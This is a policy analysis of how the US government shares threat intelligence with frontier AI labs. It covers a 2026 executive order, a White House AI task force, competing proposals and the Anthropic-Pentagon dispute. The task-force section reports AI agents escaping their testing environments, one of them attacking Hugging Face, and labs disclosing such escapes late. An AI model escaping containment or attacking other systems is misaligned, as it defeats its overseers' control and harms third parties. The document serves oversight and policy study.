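Participants also have to work out how the clearinghouse fits with existing centres such as FS-ISAC. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, some commentators have questioned the choice of Treasury to lead it because neither AI nor cybersecurity is among its main areas of expertise.

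Section 3(a) comes closer to a classified channel. Trump gave Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". An intelligence agency could therefore give a lab classified information, though it would be about what models can do rather than who is attacking the lab. The order includes no procedure for getting this information to a lab without cleared staff. The agencies could write an unclassified version, much as the NNSA did with its list of nuclear warning signs.

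Section 3(b) of the order required the agencies to design a voluntary framework for labs to give the government access to their models. A developer can ask whether an unfinished model counts as covered. If it does, the developer can let the government use it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order does not specify whether this access could include a copy of the weights. If it did, there would be another copy for thieves to steal, so the order's requirements on cybersecurity and insider risk are important.

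In section 3(c) of the order, Trump ruled out using any of this to create a compulsory licence or "preclearance" (government approval before release) for new models. The word "clearance" appears nowhere else in the order, and Trump did not mention security clearances for lab staff.

### The framework and the June memorandum

The agencies had completed the voluntary framework by August 2026, but the White House did not plan to publish it, three people familiar with the discussions told Axios (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). Only the participating companies would get the details. White House staff went through the framework with industry representatives, including some from Nvidia, and also discussed open-source models with them.

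The order makes the benchmarking process classified but has no such provision for the framework, so company staff may be able to read the unpublished framework without clearances. The order includes neither threat warnings nor help with clearances, but this is only limited evidence of what participating labs receive, because outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies added either.

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 three days after the order. Its security partnerships resemble Anthropic's proposal more closely than anything in the Plan or the order, because agencies could use them to share information about attackers. But an agency could form such a partnership without sharing any threat intelligence.

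### The task force

By autumn, escaped AI agents had become a more urgent problem for the government than stolen models. Over the summer an OpenAI agent had escaped from its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI and other companies then disclosed more escapes, often weeks or months after they happened, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). In some cases they did so only after independent researchers had found out. Officials now needed labs to report on their own systems, whereas Anthropic had been thinking mainly of foreign spies and malicious users.

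In September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). In October, CISA and the NSA led the release of voluntary guidance on securing sandboxes, the closed environments in which labs test models (CyberScoop, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, 2026). The guidance gives labs security advice from an intelligence agency, but it is public, so the people the labs are defending against can read it too.

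Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure operators and civil society groups, according to Geller (2026), *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. Trump reportedly chose Jay Clayton, the country's intelligence chief, to lead it. The vice chair is Emil Michael, who leads the Defense Department's technology work. With an intelligence official in charge, the task force would be a natural place to set up a channel like the one Anthropic proposed.

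The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI's rapid development. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Protecting labs from spies could fall under cybersecurity, but so far it is not a separate topic on the task force's public agenda.

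At a November 12 meeting, Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, The Express Tribune reported. Such standards would give labs a clearer idea of what to report, which the Plan had left open. It isn't yet public who would receive the reports, whether reporting would be mandatory, or whether the government would send anything back.

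Members also discussed how to get infrastructure operators to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. That depends partly on whether Congress renews the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. A renewal would not give lab staff security clearances or require an intelligence agency to brief them.

Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA has been absent from public discussions of the task force, which experts said could hurt the task force's work with infrastructure operators. Yet CISA's parent department, DHS, is supposed to lead the AI-ISAC under the Plan, while Treasury leads the clearinghouse and the NSA decides which models are covered. Matt Hayden, a former senior DHS official, told CyberScoop in August that any attempt to put one agency in charge of AI security would start a turf war between agencies.

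## Support, objections and rival designs

### Reception in March 2025

Few people commented on Anthropic's request for channels when the letter came out, and almost nobody argued for or against it. Ticong's short article for the technology site eWeek, *Anthropic Warns White House* (2025), gave the request its own heading. It presented the channels as a way to stop people misusing AI to carry out cyberattacks or control laboratory equipment, and said little about the theft of models, which was Anthropic's main reason for wanting better security. A forum post, *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, listed the channels and clearances among many other recommendations.

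A bot reposted Anthropic's summary on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. One commenter was disappointed that the summary covered only misuse and beating China, not AI causing harm by accident. The commenter didn't mention the channels, but the criticism applies to them, and the agent escapes of 2026 strengthened it.

### Similar requests in the same consultation

OpenAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research nonprofit, made the proposals closest to Anthropic's. A week after Anthropic's letter, OpenAI (2025) asked the government to give AI companies "the tools and classified threat intelligence" to deal with cyberattacks, weapons risks and Chinese economic espionage. The Commerce Department would oversee this sharing through a voluntary partnership that gave companies a single "front door" to the government instead of separate links to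 each intelligence agency.

OpenAI also wanted faster facility clearances for labs that support national security work, because getting one can take a year or longer. Anthropic had asked only about clearances for people, and for a different purpose. OpenAI wanted labs to be able to build custom models for national security agencies, but a facility clearance would also make it easier for a lab's security staff to receive warnings.

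IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) was more specific than Anthropic's letter. It proposed a pilot programme, similar to the electricity industry's CRISP, for AI developers. It also wanted developers to get classified cyber threat information and briefings, and suggested an existing programme at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence as a model. It did not ask for faster clearances.

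Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, called the labs' defences "woefully inadequate" and wanted the NSA, the FBI and CISA to lend the labs tools and expertise. It also proposed that intelligence agencies offer regular penetration tests, in which friendly experts try to break in. Labs that refused would lose access to defence contracts. A lab would learn about its own weaknesses from these tests, but not what a foreign intelligence service was planning.

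The Institute for Security and Technology (2025) wanted the government to help labs prepare for Security Level 5, the highest level on a scale for protecting AI against hostile states. It also proposed limited antitrust exemptions so that labs could work together on security, which would address the fear Toner had heard from labs' lawyers. It did not ask for classified channels or clearances.

Anthropic and OpenAI both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, along with Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Yet the Forum's *FMF Response* (2025) asks the government only in general terms to keep coordinating "across relevant national security agencies to facilitate information-sharing", which could mean sharing among the agencies themselves. The Forum may have left out classified channels because its other members cared less about them, or because it kept its response short.

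Several organisations wanted the government to help labs defend themselves, but only Anthropic, OpenAI and IAPS explicitly asked for classified threat information.

### Reactions to the AI-ISAC

When the AI Action Plan came out in July 2025, researchers at IAPS welcomed the proposed AI-ISAC. Joe O'Brien saw it as part of a "nervous system" that would alert the government to AI threats. Christopher Covino liked the centre but wanted more help for the labs, including a comprehensive federal threat-sharing programme and faster declassification of relevant intelligence. Their colleague Jenny Marron pointed out that the first three executive orders issued with the Plan covered only its measures to promote AI development. Marron worried that, without similar orders on security, agencies short of money and staff would put the Plan's security measures aside.

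IT-ISAC, the IT industry's information-sharing centre, objected to creating a separate centre for AI. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, it argued that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up a separate centre for phishing. If the government has intelligence about AI-driven threats, IT-ISAC wrote, "there is nothing that prevents them from sharing this today."

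IT-ISAC is right about most attacks that use AI, since a bank needs much the same warning whether a person or a model wrote the malware. Its argument is weaker for attacks on the labs, which have unusual assets and see misuse that other companies don't. But IT-ISAC could set up a group for frontier labs as an alternative to a new centre, and agencies could brief the labs separately on classified matters.

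Lack of funding was another reason for doubt. CyberScoop's *Trump AI plan pushes critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defense* reported that the Plan proposed no new spending on security. The Record's *CISA cuts $10 million annually from ISAC funding for states* reported that CISA had already decided to cut that amount from two existing information-sharing centres, which served state governments and election offices.

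### Secrecy

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025), a civil liberties group, warned in the same consultation that secrecy "can also shield the abuse and misuse of AI systems." It was writing about national security agencies' own use of AI, but its remedies would also suit a threat channel. CDT wanted agencies to review important documents for declassification and report regularly to Congress. It also wanted an independent overseer inside the executive branch with access to classified information. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the think tank CSIS, argued that discussion of AI's benefits and harms must happen in public, "not solely between technology companies and the executive branch."

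In 2026 the administration worked with AI companies on unpublished safety measures, which gave critics an actual case of secrecy to object to. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that lawmakers had attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed ways to strengthen Executive Order 14409 and argued that the country should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" without verifiable evidence.

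These criticisms were not aimed at Anthropic's letter and only partly apply to it. The unpublished framework concerns the government's access to new models before release, so outsiders have a strong claim to know its rules. But publishing a warning like the hypothetical one about a stolen password would defeat its purpose.

A threat channel would still need rules about who can join, what labs may reveal about their users and what labs get in return. The government could publish those rules and keep the warnings secret, as it did with the information-sharing procedures under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The congressional intelligence committees could then check how agencies used the channel.

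### Small and open-weight developers

In defending open models, whose weights anyone can download, CDT also warned of the "opaque centralization of power" in a few large AI companies. Classified channels could add to that centralization. A lab that got early warnings would be more secure than its smaller rivals, and Anthropic wanted federal purchasing rules to reward security. A start-up without a government sponsor could not get security clearances for its staff, however good its own security was.

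Open-weight developers have less need for some of these warnings because nobody has to steal weights that are already public. They would still want to know if someone had tampered with their training data or was trying to steal an unreleased model. The government could send them unclassified versions of the warnings and sponsor clearances for a few people at smaller companies, as it has done for critical infrastructure. IAPS suggested starting with AI developers and extending the programme to other AI and computing companies if it worked.

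The objection is stronger against the 2026 framework than against Anthropic's proposal, because early access to a new model gives "trusted partners" a commercial advantage, while a warning about a spy has little commercial value.

### Security arguments and commercial interests

Some also suspect that companies talk about national security to win government favours. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI calls on Trump to eliminate restrictions on the AI industry* (2025) described OpenAI's submission as "predictably controversial" for warning about Chinese AI firms while asking the government to put speed ahead of regulatory scrutiny.

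OpenAI openly proposed that AI companies give the government knowledge and access in exchange for relief from state AI laws. The same package included classified threat intelligence and liability protection.

Anthropic did not ask for legal relief in return for sharing information. In the same letter it accepted that the government should require developers to test their models if there was evidence of critical national security risks. But it also had a commercial interest, since it wanted the government to look for uses of AI wherever federal employees process text, images, audio or video, which would mean many sales. The best reply to the suspicion that the proposal was self-serving is that IAPS, which sells no models, also wanted labs to get classified briefings.

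### Privacy

Kris Bondi, who runs the identity verification company Mimoto, told CyberScoop after the Plan came out that security efforts that rely on surveillance create their own risks. Bondi was talking about AI and security in general, but the point matters for labs because they can read users' very personal conversations. If a lab reports some of these conversations to an intelligence agency, its users may reasonably feel that the agency is watching them through the lab.

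Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposed limits on information sharing in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (July 2026). Companies could share suspicious patterns of behaviour and high-risk prompts and outputs, but not logs that identify users. The body receiving this information would not take part in foreign intelligence collection or domestic law enforcement.

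These limits would help, although a prompt can reveal who wrote it even after the lab removes the name. With a strict separation from law enforcement, the lab would also need another route for emergencies, because if it finds a user who seems to be preparing a biological attack, someone has to tell the FBI who that user is.

### The Pentagon dispute

Working closely with the government can also threaten a lab's independence. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, shows how quickly such a relationship can break down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February 2026 that the company had been the first frontier lab to deploy models on the government's classified networks (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). Fortune (2026) reported that before the dispute Claude was one of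 the few language models approved for classified use at the department.

Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. These dates come from the appeals court's opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

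Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude so that it would not perform national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

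The rulings differ partly because the cases involve different laws. The law in the California case covers adversaries who might deliberately sabotage government systems, while the one in the Washington case requires no bad motive, according to Yang Chen in *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*. The appeals court delayed the effect of its decision, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

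The designation restricts the use of Claude, and no public account suggests that it stops agencies from warning Anthropic about spies. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, says that for customers it covered only work done directly under the Defense Department's contracts. But the NSA, which is likely to have useful warnings, is part of that department and answers to the official who called Anthropic a risk.

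Some contact with the government continued. CAISI still had its testing agreement with Anthropic in May, two months after the designation. The September advisory on distillation covered Claude, but this doesn't prove that the agencies were talking to Anthropic, because they could have relied on the account it had published months earlier. It is not publicly known whether any intelligence agency was giving Anthropic classified warnings before the dispute or, if one was, whether it stopped.

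In a second clash, Hersman writes, the government forced Anthropic on June 12 to take down two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over what Anthropic called a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic restored access on June 30 after reaching an agreement. A lab that finds a jailbreak in its own model now has reason to fear losing weeks of business if it tells the government. Hersman therefore wanted rules against using shared threat information to punish companies.

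Clearances are also vulnerable, because lab staff who hold them through a defence contract could lose access to classified information when the contract ends, just as relations are at their worst. Sponsorship by a department that doesn't buy the lab's products would be safer. The problem extends beyond Anthropic. CCIA, a technology trade association, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors uncertain about what could make them a supply chain risk.

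A March 2026 commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argued that Anthropic had "overreached" by seeking restrictions beyond what the law requires, but it also identified a need for more sharing. It noted that labs don't understand classified threat intelligence and that the government doesn't have their technical expertise.

### An AI threat fusion center

Hersman's proposed AI Threat Fusion Center would be a permanent organisation where government and company experts with security clearances work together. It would pass classified threat information between companies and the government, test AI models against secret intelligence and help in a crisis. Companies and the government would jointly govern it. Hersman would base its legal powers and oversight on those of the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together information from several agencies.

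Anthropic put conventional cyber threats first, but Hersman would prioritise chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, starting with biological ones. Companies already have ways to share unclassified cyber information but no established way to share information about biological threats. Export control laws discourage such sharing, because a lab that passes on findings useful for making weapons may face penalties. A formal body could set out who may receive these findings, although Congress might have to change the law.

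Hersman accepts that clearing company staff will remain slow, so the center would rely on a small core of cleared experts, one-time briefings for others and less classified versions of reports. The center could handle the hypothetical warning about a stolen password, since Hersman wants companies to share evidence of foreign targeting, among other things. But model theft would not be its priority, and a new organisation needs money, secure buildings and agreement among agencies. If the only aim is to warn a few labs about spies, cleared staff and a regular contact at the FBI would be much cheaper.

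### A critical infrastructure sector

IAPS wanted the government to make AI and advanced computing a critical infrastructure sector, with DHS as the responsible department. The sector would include AI developers, large cloud companies and chip makers. This would give the labs a permanent contact in government and make it easier to include them in programmes that already brief infrastructure companies. It would also cover companies other than the frontier labs, probably including infrastructure companies such as Fireworks, which Anthropic's proposal left out.

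The weakness is that DHS would rely heavily on CISA. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance thought CISA lacked "the bench strength" to take part in planning for AI-driven cyber threats, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, wanted the government to empower the agency to work with frontier labs on urgent software flaws. Unless CISA gets more staff, designation might give the labs an official contact with little information to share.

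### The limits of voluntary sharing

In its November 2025 report, CNAS doubted voluntary sharing because it was concerned that a handful of companies hold most of the expertise in advanced AI, while the government is "playing catch-up". If labs share only what they choose to, officials may not hear about the most embarrassing incidents. The delayed disclosures of escaped agents in 2026 support this concern.

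A legal duty to report serious incidents would be one answer, but the administration has shown little interest in this kind of regulation. In October 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross warned against overregulating AI and called for closer collaboration with industry (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*).

A reporting duty would also cover only half of what Anthropic wanted, which was for labs and intelligence agencies to share information with each other. Congress can require a lab to report that an AI agent escaped or that someone broke into its servers, but it would be much harder to require the NSA to tell a lab about an intercepted message regardless of the risk to the source.
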